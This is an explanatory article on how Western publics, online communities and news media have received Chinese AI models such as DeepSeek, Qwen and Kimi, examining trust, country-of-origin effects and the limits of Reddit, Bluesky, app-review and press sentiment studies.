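# How Western publics and online communities receive Chinese AI models, and how national origin shapes trust in AI

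## Chinese AI models in the West and what it means to trust them

Chinese AI models are those developed by companies based in China, even if they run elsewhere, such as a copy of DeepSeek in a data centre in Virginia. Most are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. The best known in the West is DeepSeek, made by a Hangzhou company of the same name. Others include Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Since January 2025, people in North America and Europe have been able to use Chinese models about as easily as American ones, often for less money.

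Western reactions to Chinese AI models have been mixed. Consumers pushed DeepSeek's app to the top of the download charts within a week of the launch that made it famous, programmers built products on Chinese models, and several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices. The distrust is harder to explain than to observe, because a person who says "I don't trust it" may doubt that the model works, doubt that it is honest, fear for their data, dislike the Chinese government, or prefer products from their own country.

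### From Ernie Bot to Kimi K3

Chinese chatbots began badly. Baidu, a Chinese search company, launched Ernie Bot in 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and testers soon found that it refused questions about the Tiananmen crackdown or human rights in Xinjiang, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models as a group from approaching ChatGPT's level.

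DeepSeek upset that forecast. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's best models at a fraction of the usual cost, and let anyone download the model. Rai and Purnell (2025) reported in *What is China’s DeepSeek* that the app had been downloaded 1.6 million times by 25 January and was number one in the iPhone app stores of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, among others. By Monday 27 January it ranked above ChatGPT in the American store, according to the German broadcaster DW.

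That same Monday, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips power most advanced AI, fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more of Nvidia's chips, and R1 seemed to need fewer. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Neither the download chart nor the share price measures trust. Downloads reflect curiosity as much as confidence, and the share price followed a guess about the demand for chips.

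Other Chinese developers soon became familiar names among Western programmers. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has its roots in Tsinghua University and makes GLM. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of important models that developers have published for download. Two of the eight entries for 2023 and 2024 are Chinese, as are nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The latest entries include Kimi K3, from July 2026, which was strong enough that analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the gap with the United States could shrink to "weeks".

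By December 2026 the gap had not shrunk that far, but it was a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with Artificial Analysis's composite index of test scores, counting how many days earlier a proprietary model on public sale had first reached each downloadable model's score. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was 64. On 3 December the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A Western user who wants to download a model therefore gets a higher-scoring one from China than from the United States.

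Other measures put the gap somewhat wider. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four months. The gap is larger in hacking skill. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a UK–US test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

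Ordinary users see less of a difference. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, so they cannot react to its country of origin. The site turns their votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Kimi K3 as the highest Chinese entry for 16 to 22 November 2026, in 22nd place with 1488 points. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527. Under the standard Elo formula, that 39-point gap means that voters prefer the leader in only about 56 of 100 comparisons.

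### Using a developer's service or running the model oneself

People can use a Chinese model in two basic ways, which raise different worries. The first is through a hosted service, an app or programming interface that the developer runs and that receives whatever the user types. The second is to download the model and run it on their own machines, which anyone can do if the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model answers. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones, such as Claude and GPT, are available only from their developers or through their partners.

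Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads the weights controls that copy of the model but cannot check what it was trained on.

The effect on data is the clearest. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek collects, processes and stores personal data in China, so anyone who types a medical question into the app sends it there. A downloaded copy of the model sends nothing to DeepSeek. Companies commonly use a copy run by a Western cloud provider, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon all began to offer R1 within weeks of its launch. A spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' inputs and outputs with the makers of the models, so its customers have to trust Amazon with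 their data.

Chinese rules from 2023 require the output of generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app enforced the limits with a second layer of control on top of the model. Early users saw R1 begin to reason about a sensitive question, and then the text would vanish and a refusal would replace it. Running the model locally avoids much of this censorship, but some of the slant remains because it comes from training and is part of the weights. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 and published a version from which it said it had removed the political censorship.

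Users of a hosted model also depend on its developer, who can raise the price, change the model without notice or shut it down. A government can also block the service. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but its users still need the developer to publish the next version. James Wang, a technology investor, told ChinaFile that nothing forces Chinese companies to stay open and that they may close their models if they gain a lead.

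Open weights also give people less freedom when a model is too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than any home computer has. Small open models run on a laptop, but people who want the strongest Chinese models without using the developer's servers will usually rent a copy hosted by someone else.

A survey question such as "Do you trust DeepSeek?" does not specify whether it refers to the company's app or to its model running on someone else's server, and most people have probably encountered only the app. An engineer who runs Qwen on her employer's server could truthfully say that she distrusts Chinese AI services but uses a Chinese model every day.

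### Two kinds of trust, and how to count it

Trusting something means being willing to rely on it when doing so could turn out badly. With an AI system, two separate beliefs can support that willingness. Functionality trust is the belief that the system is competent and will do the task. Human-like trust is the belief that the system, or those behind it, is honest and means well, which are qualities people look for in each other.

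A student who gives R1 an integral and copies the result shows functionality trust. If the same student asks R1 about Taiwan and suspects that the answer repeats the Chinese government's position, the student lacks human-like trust in it. A person can have either kind of trust without the other, and for many purposes only competence matters. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, pointed out to ChinaFile that businesses mostly use these models for questions like "Where is my order?", which leave little room for propaganda. Conversely, a person may think a small public-interest chatbot is entirely well-meant but not rely on it for arithmetic.

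It is also often unclear whether human-like trust is placed in the model, the company or the state that governs the company. A user might consider DeepSeek's engineers honest and still expect that the Chinese authorities could obtain the data the company stores.

Pollsters often summarize answers about trust as net trust, the percentage of people who trust something minus the percentage who distrust it.

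| | Trust | Distrust | Don't know | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 56% | 4% | −16 |
| Model B | 12% | 28% | 60% | −16 |

The net figures are identical, but opinion of the two models is very different. Nearly everyone has a view of Model A, and those views are fairly evenly split. Most people have no opinion of Model B, but among the 40% who do, distrust outweighs trust by more than two to one. If the undecided later split in the same proportions, Model B would have 30% trust and 70% distrust, a net score of −40, even though nobody who already had an opinion had changed it. A large "don't know" share pulls the net figure towards zero. This can be especially misleading when comparing American and Chinese models, because an unfamiliar product may have a mild score only because few people have an opinion of it.

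### What a country's name does to a judgement

Marketing researchers have long studied the country-of-origin effect, a change in how people judge a product caused by knowing where it was made. *The influence of country-of-origin on consumers' purchase intention* (Blanco-Encomienda, Chen and Molina-Muñoz, 2024) traces the idea to a 1965 study by Schooler, which found that a product's country of origin biased buyers' evaluations of it. Later researchers documented stereotypes that can help or harm a product, including the beliefs that Japanese appliances are reliable, French fashion is stylish, and goods labeled "Made in China" are cheap and inferior.

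The effect can have several different causes. One is inference about quality. Han showed in 1989 that buyers who know little about a brand judge it by what they believe about its country. Someone who has never used Kimi and assumes it is a poor imitation of ChatGPT is making this kind of inference. Xu Chenggang made a more informed one when he reasoned that Chinese censorship would lead to weak Chinese models. Such inferences should give way to good evidence about the product. They can also be favorable. After R1, a programmer might expect the next Chinese release to be both good and cheap.

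Consumer ethnocentrism is a preference for domestic goods because buying them feels right or loyal. An American office manager may agree that Qwen does the job as well as an American model and still choose the American one because she thinks the money should stay in the country. She would pass over the French model Mistral for the same reason. For a Dutch or Canadian user, ethnocentrism counts against ChatGPT as much as against DeepSeek, so it cannot explain any preference Europeans have for American models over Chinese ones.

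Animosity is hostility towards a particular country that makes people less willing to use its products, even products they think are good. For example, a Czech user might rate Kimi highly but refuse to use it because of Beijing's conduct in Hong Kong. Better test scores or a lower price would not change his mind, but he may have no objection to a South Korean model.

A model's country of origin can also give people accurate information. Someone who declines to use DeepSeek's app because the company is subject to Chinese law and its privacy policy places the data in China is responding to origin, but not necessarily out of prejudice or a grudge. She is inferring how the company might act, while someone who buys a kettle because it is Japanese is inferring how well it is made. A drop in trust after people learn where a model comes from is therefore not proof of bias. Judging whether the drop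 is reasonable takes evidence about the models and the companies.

*AI's Country-of-Origin Effect*, a post from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, instead uses the term for differences in what the models write. It compared how ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek explained US support for Ukraine, and found that DeepSeek put more weight on American self-interest, although it also cited Russian war crimes. One question to three systems is thin evidence. The finding is also about how models behave, and people could react to a model's origin even if every model gave the same answers.

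Techno-nationalism is the view that a country's technology is a matter of national strength and rivalry. It is concerned with power, whereas ethnocentrism is about what a loyal shopper ought to buy. Examples include Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik, the February 2025 speech in Paris in which the American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned that working with authoritarian regimes on AI means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and the White House plan of July 2025, which called for leading open models "founded on American values". To someone who thinks this way, Chinese models become more worrying as they improve, so high functionality trust and strong opposition can go together.

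Much of what looks like a reaction to a product's country may instead be a reaction to its brand. Blanco-Encomienda and colleagues surveyed 340 smartphone users in China and modeled the links between their image of a phone's country, their image of its brand and their intention to buy. The country's image affected that intention only indirectly, by improving or damaging the brand's image. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in their twenties, judging phones in China, so the finding may not apply to Western views of AI models, and a single survey cannot establish which attitude came first. Still, the result makes it plausible that people come to know a country mainly through a few brands.

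Western attention to Chinese AI centred at first on DeepSeek, and it came suddenly. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five families of models and found that the highest peak came at the launch of DeepSeek's R1, after which posts fell to a low, flat level. A Westerner's view of DeepSeek may therefore rest on a few days of headlines about a market crash and censored answers, while their view of ChatGPT rests on years of use. A poll comparing the two can't separate the effect of country from the effects of brand, familiarity and the model's behaviour. To isolate the effect of country, a researcher has to keep the AI the same and change only where people are told it comes from.

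## How Reddit and Bluesky users received DeepSeek and its American rivals

Social media posts show what people write about DeepSeek without a pollster's prompting, but researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of its nationality. They have mostly studied Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, such as r/ChatGPT and r/DeepSeek. Reddit posts about DeepSeek became more negative after R1's launch in January 2025, but much of the anger came from people who wanted to use the app and couldn't connect.

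### Measuring a reaction on Reddit

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied how opinion shifted around 35 model releases by six companies, of which only DeepSeek is Chinese. They used 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI systems, dated October 2022 to December 2025, after discarding deleted and removed posts.

The researchers first had to identify which model each post was about, since users write "GPT4", "ChatGPT4" or just the company's name. They listed 189 models by company, family, generation and size, and had a language model match explicit mentions to the list. To check the results, one researcher marked up 397 posts by hand. The language model had exactly matched 83% of the 601 mentions in those posts, and it assigned every mention it found to the right company.

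The same language model then labelled each post that mentioned a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative. Questions, benchmark news and excitement about trying a new release counted as neutral unless the writer reported a good or bad experience or took a clear stance. Three people labelled 150 posts as a test, and the model matched their majority verdict on 82% of them. Most of its mistakes were neutral posts labelled as positive or negative. It correctly labelled 40 of the 42 negative posts but only 61 of the 82 neutral ones. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report accuracy for each label but not for each company, so any tilt for or against DeepSeek by the model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, could have gone unnoticed.

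Finally, they compared posts from equal periods before and after each release. For each company, the period was usually the shortest gap between two of its releases, to keep one launch from affecting the results for the next. They kept only posts that mentioned no other company's models, calculated the shares of positive and negative posts in each period, and subtracted the earlier shares from the later ones. The last two columns below give these changes in percentage points.

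| Release | Days before and after | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | 55 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 131 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT's launch) | 46 | 47 | 3,535 | +6.5 | +19.7 |

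R1 has the worst combination of the five, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues call it the most negative outlier in their data. But the figures compare each company only with its own recent past, so they do not show that Reddit users liked DeepSeek less than ChatGPT.

### What 119 posts can support

The "before" group for R1 has only 119 posts. If 19 more of them had been negative, the 16-point rise in negative share would have disappeared, and about ten fewer positive posts would have erased the fall in positive share. The shares for the 2,253 later posts are accurate to within about two points, while the earlier shares are uncertain by as much as nine. The rise in negativity is too large to put down to chance, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 25 points. The fall in positive share is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. These calculations treat every post as independent,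 although some people post many times.

DeepSeek had released its previous model, V3, on 26 December 2024, 25 days before R1. The 119 earlier posts are therefore responses to V3 from the few people who followed DeepSeek before it was famous. After R1 there were 19 times as many posts, nearly all of them from a new wave of interest. The 16-point gap mostly reflects the difference between a small group of enthusiasts and the much larger group that posted after R1, so it is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

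The negative share of posts about ChatGPT also rose after its debut, by 19.7 points, which was more than the rise for R1, though the baseline was only 47 posts. Negative posts are common on Reddit whatever the product, making up 38% of the whole collection, compared with 20% for positive posts. When a product goes from a few dozen admirers to thousands of users, some of the rise in complaints reflects Reddit's normal level of complaint. R1 still did worse than ChatGPT in one respect, because ChatGPT's positive share rose by 6.5 points at the same time.

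### What people complained about and what they praised

Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a program to propose themes from the posts and merge duplicates, leaving 236 themes. The program then labeled each post with the themes that applied. The researchers read 20 randomly chosen posts for each of the themes that changed most after a release.

The theme that grew most after R1's launch, by 14.9 points, was disappointment that an expected feature was missing or different. Posts in this theme and in two about reliability described error messages, downtime and failed log-ins. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, found DeepSeek impressive but complained that "it just throws error after error after error". Rahimzadeh and colleagues call the launch a "demand shock", in which a large new audience wanted to use R1 and the company's servers could not handle the demand.

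Praise grew as well. Posts comparing and evaluating models rose by 11.2 points, and this theme had the highest proportion of positive posts among those that grew. People admired R1's skill, its performance for the price and its challenge to OpenAI. Another paraphrased post reads "DeepSeek's engineers are absolute geniuses". Posts about self-hosting and privacy, which were mostly neutral, rose by 7.5 points as developers discussed running the model themselves.

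The complaint most clearly tied to China was censorship, which users discovered when R1 refused politically sensitive questions or deleted its answers. Rahimzadeh and colleagues list it among the causes of the poor reception, but it was not one of the five themes that grew most, all of which grew by at least 7.5 points. A separate theme about privacy and data security shrank by 3.3 points. The program checked each post only against themes it had found in the same batch, so posts about one subject may have been split between similar themes, and small differences deserve little weight.

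The negative share therefore combines different feelings. A user who got error messages all evening had lost some functionality trust, or had at least found the service unreliable, but still wanted to use DeepSeek, and more computing capacity would have solved the problem. A user who watched an answer about Tiananmen vanish had reason to doubt the system's honesty. The researchers did not divide the 16 points by cause, so censorship's share is unknown, though the descriptions of the posts suggest that it was the smaller part.

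### American models have bad launches too

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release after ChatGPT's debut. When it replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a companion, and others said their writing and coding routines had broken. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, when the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 percentage points. GPT-5's figures are much more reliable than R1's because there are thousands of posts on each side of the comparison.

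Opinion of Claude shifted for reasons unrelated to nationality. Claude 4 had the most favourable shift in the study, partly because Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available alongside the model, and posts about coding and automation multiplied. Claude users had also been unhappy beforehand, and their complaints about declining quality and inconsistent behaviour faded after the release. But the share of posts about prices and usage limits rose by 3.1 points. The share of negative posts rose again by 6.4 points after Claude 4.1, amid a performance bug and new weekly usage limits.

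Reactions to Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show that people can distrust an American model because of who controls it. The shares of positive and negative sentiment both rose, but only the negative rise was statistically significant. Some complaints were the usual ones about limits and declining quality. But Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Musk came up in many themes, as the man who had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, as the person suspected of putting censorship in the model's hidden instructions, and as a political figure. Users also wrote about Grok as if it had a personality, often a political one.

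DeepSeek's critics suspected that its answers served the Chinese government, much as Grok's critics suspected that its answers served Musk. Both groups lacked human-like trust because they thought someone with an agenda was behind the model. This makes it harder to attribute all suspicion of DeepSeek to hostility towards China, since Reddit users voiced a similar suspicion about an American billionaire. But someone who distrusts Grok for this reason can switch to ChatGPT and still use American AI, whereas a worry about the Chinese state also applies to Qwen and Kimi.

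### Why other studies found mostly praise

Katta (2025), in *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit*, reported that of 10,733 comments about ChatGPT, DeepSeek and AI in general, 54% were positive, 25.8% negative and 20.2% neutral. These percentages cover all three topics together, so the 54% does not measure opinion of DeepSeek. Katta also chose the discussion threads by hand, and about 39% of the comments were written before 2025, and so before R1 existed.

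The scoring method also pushed the result upward. Katta used VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words and adds up the scores. It converts the total, x, into a number between −1 and +1 with the formula x/√(x² + 15), and scores above 0.05 are usually counted as positive. The word "like" is worth +1.5, so the comment "It looks like DeepSeek is offline" scores 1.5/√17.25, or 0.36, well above the cutoff. "Like" was one of the most frequent words in the comments, and Katta took its frequency as a sign that users were interested and optimistic. VADER had scored 97.7% in a test against human labels, but on a different set of texts.

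In *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek*, Patel, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same word list to DeepSeek alone. Of 7,400 posts they collected from r/DeepSeek between January and May 2025, along with 39,249 comments, 47% were scored positive and 24% negative. Some of their printed examples show problems with the scoring. In one "positive" post, a user asks whether AI will ever truly reason as humans do, which is not a judgment of DeepSeek. In a "negative" one, a user argues that if the US government blocks DeepSeek, it must be exactly what people need. VADER's score reflected the abuse of the government but not the support for DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their tools struggle with irony, and they suspect that VADER scored sarcastic jokes as hostile.

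Word lists explain only part of the gap between the two studies. The 47% is the share of posts that were positive over five months, while the −8.1 for R1 is a change between two periods. Both can be right, because a share can fall and still be fairly high. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also left out every post that named another company's model, so a post saying that DeepSeek had beaten ChatGPT could not count in its favour. In r/DeepSeek, comments comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT were about 91% positive, the most positive topic that Patel and colleagues found.

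The number of comments on each topic also indicates how much censorship mattered. The largest topic, open-source models, has 17,719 comments, while online censorship has 272. The second figure is a minimum because the software puts each comment under only one topic, so a remark about censorship in a discussion of open weights would count under open weights. People who discussed censorship seldom took part in the technical discussions, and vice versa. The subreddit seems to have had two audiences, one interested in the model's abilities and the other in its censorship.

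Server trouble appears in both studies. Users in r/DeepSeek linked to the company's service-status page 59 times. One complained that high traffic had made the app reject every prompt, and told newcomers "You guys ruined it for us". VADER correctly scored that comment as negative, but the user had liked DeepSeek enough to resent sharing it.

App-store reviews show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking ChatGPT and DeepSeek in April 2025* (Alhusseini and Feizi-Derakhshi, 2025) covers 2,000 Google Play reviews of each app by users in the United States. About 69% of the ChatGPT reviews were positive and 7% negative. DeepSeek did significantly worse, and its reviewers complained mainly about connections and service. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) covers 17,012 English-language reviews of six apps, written between September 2025 and May 2026. Sentiment differed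 significantly between the apps, and Claude had the largest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%. Complaints centred on advertising, logging in, unreliable servers and subscription prices, and 83% of the reviews about server reliability were negative.

Some DeepSeek reviews raised its Chinese origin and the privacy of users' data, a theme that Hossain and colleagues found for no other app. They call the finding exploratory, because their software was bad at recognizing abstract subjects such as trust. The people most put off by a Chinese company are also mostly missing from the reviews, since hardly anyone reviews an app they refused to install.

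### How news of R1 spread on Bluesky

Huynh and colleagues studied why people on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, started posting about DeepSeek. They measured attention to DeepSeek, not opinions of it. They used "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers, to find 17 groups, six connected with AI and eleven from academic fields. They mapped who followed whom in each group and searched posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for the word "deepseek".

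Their method borrows from the mathematics of epidemics. A user counts as active for 24 hours after posting about DeepSeek. Someone who has not yet posted may start for two reasons: people they follow are talking about it, or they have heard the news elsewhere. The rate at which a given user starts is

rate = β × e + μ

where e is the number of active accounts that the user follows, β is the influence of each one, and μ is the effect of everything outside the network. The researchers estimated μ for 27 January, the day of the stock-market fall, from users who followed nobody active and so could not have caught the topic from their network. They measured γ, the rate at which people stopped posting, directly. That left β, which they chose so that the calculated curve matched the real one.

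They used these to calculate R₀ = (β/γ) × λ, where λ reflects how densely the group's members follow one another. As with a disease, talk can grow from user to user without further news if R₀ is above 1, and it dies out if R₀ is below 1.

| Group | Members who posted about DeepSeek | Effect of outside news on 27 January, compared with normal | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
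| Anti-AI activists | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI researchers | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer scientists | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economists | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociologists and anthropologists | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Geneticists | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

The two activist groups reacted to the news almost identically, but the discussion spread further among AI's supporters and peaked a day and a half later. Sociologists' mentions of DeepSeek grew by the largest multiple, mainly because they had hardly mentioned it before, so even a small burst was a large relative increase.

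The release on 20 January produced only a small rise in posts, in the groups closest to AI. The other groups stayed almost silent until the stock market fell a week later. Many people outside the field therefore first discussed DeepSeek as a story about America's technological lead, before they had used it. If a country's name affects trust, it could plausibly have done so then, although counts of posts can't show that it did.

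The R₀ figures are estimates without margins of error, and the method overcounts participants because it treats people who return to the subject as new. In one group, it gave 2.4 times the actual number. Starter packs also favour prominent accounts. The researchers did not measure opinion, so the pro-AI activists could have been celebrating DeepSeek or worrying about it.

### Developers and the later Chinese models

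Developers who run models on their own machines gather on Reddit in r/LocalLLaMA, which accounted for 24% of the DeepSeek posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues analysed. The subreddit is named after Meta's LLaMA, an American model, but its members discuss open-weight models in general.

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied how this community judges open models. They closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments, selected from 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and the end of January 2025. They found that members disagreed over the word "open". Some, whom they call purists, insist on strict conditions, such as publication of the training data and code, while pragmatists welcome any release they can use, including one that offers only the weights.

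Neither position depends on a model's nationality. A purist who rejects DeepSeek because its training data are secret must reject Meta's Llama for the same reason, and a pragmatist can use both. Members' reasons for choosing open models also have little to do with country. They want a model that nobody can change or withdraw, to keep their data at home, and to escape restrictions on what a model will answer. A Chinese model on their own computer meets the first two wishes better than an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. However, Lee and colleagues did not ask about origin, and their material stops ten days after R1 appeared. It shows what standards developers were likely to apply to Chinese models, but not what they concluded.

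Far less evidence exists on how users received later Chinese releases. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted 136 posts in the 25 days before and 162 in the 25 days after. The positive share rose by 8.6 percentage points and the negative share by 3.7, but with so few posts the shift could be due to chance. The fall in volume is clearer, from about 90 posts a day for R1 to five or six a day for DeepSeek by the following summer. DeepSeek had no second surge on Bluesky either, whereas mentions of ChatGPT jumped for GPT-5 and mentions of Claude settled at a higher level than before.

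Qwen and Kimi barely appear in either study. Huynh and colleagues tracked only DeepSeek and four American families of models, so they did not count mentions of Qwen or Kimi. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found about 363,500 Reddit posts that mentioned any model, of which 7,209 mentioned Alibaba's models and 884 mentioned Moonshot's. They analysed releases only for companies with more than 10,000 mentions, which excluded Alibaba, with 9,518. Qwen's own subreddit had only 976 posts, so at least six in seven of the posts about Alibaba's models appeared elsewhere. People seem to have discussed Qwen as one tool among several, and not to have formed a community around it as users of ChatGPT and DeepSeek did. None of these studies samples Hacker News, where many American programmers discuss new releases, and the Reddit data end months before Kimi K3.

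### Who writes the posts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out that people who discuss AI on Reddit are likely to be more technical than the public and quicker to try new products. Most DeepSeek posts, 59%, came from r/DeepSeek itself, so the sample may lean toward fans. For Claude, however, the researchers found that 36.7% of posts in its own subreddits were negative, against 28.7% elsewhere, perhaps because regular users run into more problems. There is no such comparison for DeepSeek.

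These subreddits are an uncertain guide to Western opinion because they run mainly in English. The data include Indians and Brazilians who post in English but miss Germans who discuss DeepSeek in German on other sites. Reddit posts do not normally reveal the writer's country, so the Reddit results cannot show, for example, whether Canadians reacted differently from Americans, who have more reason to see OpenAI as their own.

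Some of the enthusiasm for DeepSeek also came from people with an interest in promoting it. Paul and Nellis (2025), in *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, reported on research by the online analysis firm Graphika. Graphika found that accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media began spreading coverage of the launch on X, Facebook and other platforms days before the market fell, and promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance in AI. In Graphika's summary, its chief intelligence officer, Jack Stubbs, describes a range of actors that China can quickly mobilize to present itself as overtaking the United States. Much of this was ordinary national publicity, since embassies and state newspapers are open about whom they represent.

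Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between 21 January and 4 February 2025 and judged 3,388 of them, or 8%, to be fake. Most of the fake profiles were on X. They posted in English, claimed to be in the United States or Europe, and often copied the same words of praise. Cyabra considers this pattern typical of Chinese networks and suggests that the Chinese government may have been involved, but it offers no direct evidence of who ran the profiles.

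Several details weaken the claim that fake accounts created the excitement about DeepSeek. Cyabra estimates that 15% of the accounts discussing DeepSeek on X were fake and says this is double the usual rate, so about half of the fakes would be expected in a discussion of any subject. It gives no error rate for its judgements. Some of the fake accounts were promoting cryptocurrency scams or a rival of DeepSeek. The fake accounts were most active on 3 February, a week after DeepSeek had reached the top of the American app store. They may have made the praise on X look more widespread than it was, but they can hardly have created the original surge of interest, and they do not explain why posts on Reddit turned more negative.

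Money has also gone into promoting the opposite view. In 2026 *Wired* reported that influencers were being paid to praise American AI and warn their followers about Chinese AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The campaign has links to Build American AI, a non-profit that Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) identified as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. Social media posts from 2026 that call Chinese AI a threat to jobs or privacy may therefore also be advertising. Nobody has measured how much of the online distrust comes from such campaigns.

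AI-written posts add a further difficulty because a paid operation can use them to sound like many different people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose operators asked in Chinese for posts in English and Chinese, then published them on several platforms while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. No evidence connects this group with DeepSeek, but Cyabra recognized fakes partly by their identical comments, and a chatbot can word every comment differently. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they could not reliably identify AI-written posts in their Reddit data, so their counts may include some.

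## How Western news media described Chinese models

Many people outside the AI field first discussed DeepSeek when the stock market fell, so they probably learned of it from the news. Western journalists presented the company as America's rival, a security threat, a feat of low-cost engineering, a possible copier of ChatGPT and an exporter of Chinese censorship. Media researchers call such angles frames. The few available counts suggest that Western coverage of DeepSeek was more negative than Chinese coverage. Some of that gap probably has little to do with DeepSeek, because North American news is more negative than news from other regions about AI in general and about other subjects.

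### Counting the tone of coverage

The launch of R1 drew about 70,000 media mentions worldwide, according to Bulldog Reporter, a public-relations trade site. The study that measured the tone of this coverage most directly used only 27 articles, all in English, with 14 from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones. The researchers used a program with built-in word lists to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, which produced 1,039 labels.

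| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western outlets (549 labels) | 7.8% | 65.6% | 26.6% |
| Chinese outlets (490 labels) | 18.4% | 64.7% | 16.9% |

Western outlets published more than three negative sentences for every positive one, while Chinese outlets published roughly equal numbers. The difference was highly significant, but the test treated the sentences as independent. The average Western article contained 42 of them, so two or three very negative articles could have shifted the result.

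In the Western articles, the negative passages were mostly about market disruption, geopolitical tension and security, and the positive ones about efficiency and technical progress. A negative sentence is not always a criticism of the model. For example, a sentence about Nvidia's losses could count as negative even though investors sold the shares because DeepSeek's model seemed so good.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides a baseline from before R1. It covers 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were about AI, and the other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Two language models judged the tone of each article. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative,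 compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. For articles on other subjects, the North American figure was higher, at 40.8%, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere.

North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a lesson about risk or harm. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' general tone, that gap shrank to 5 points. An American and a Chinese newspaper would therefore probably have described DeepSeek differently even if its origin had not influenced their coverage. In the study of 27 articles, the gap in negative sentences was about 10 points, smaller than the gap of at least 18 points that Piper and Pearman found for AI in general. The comparison is rough, since one study counts sentences and the other whole articles.

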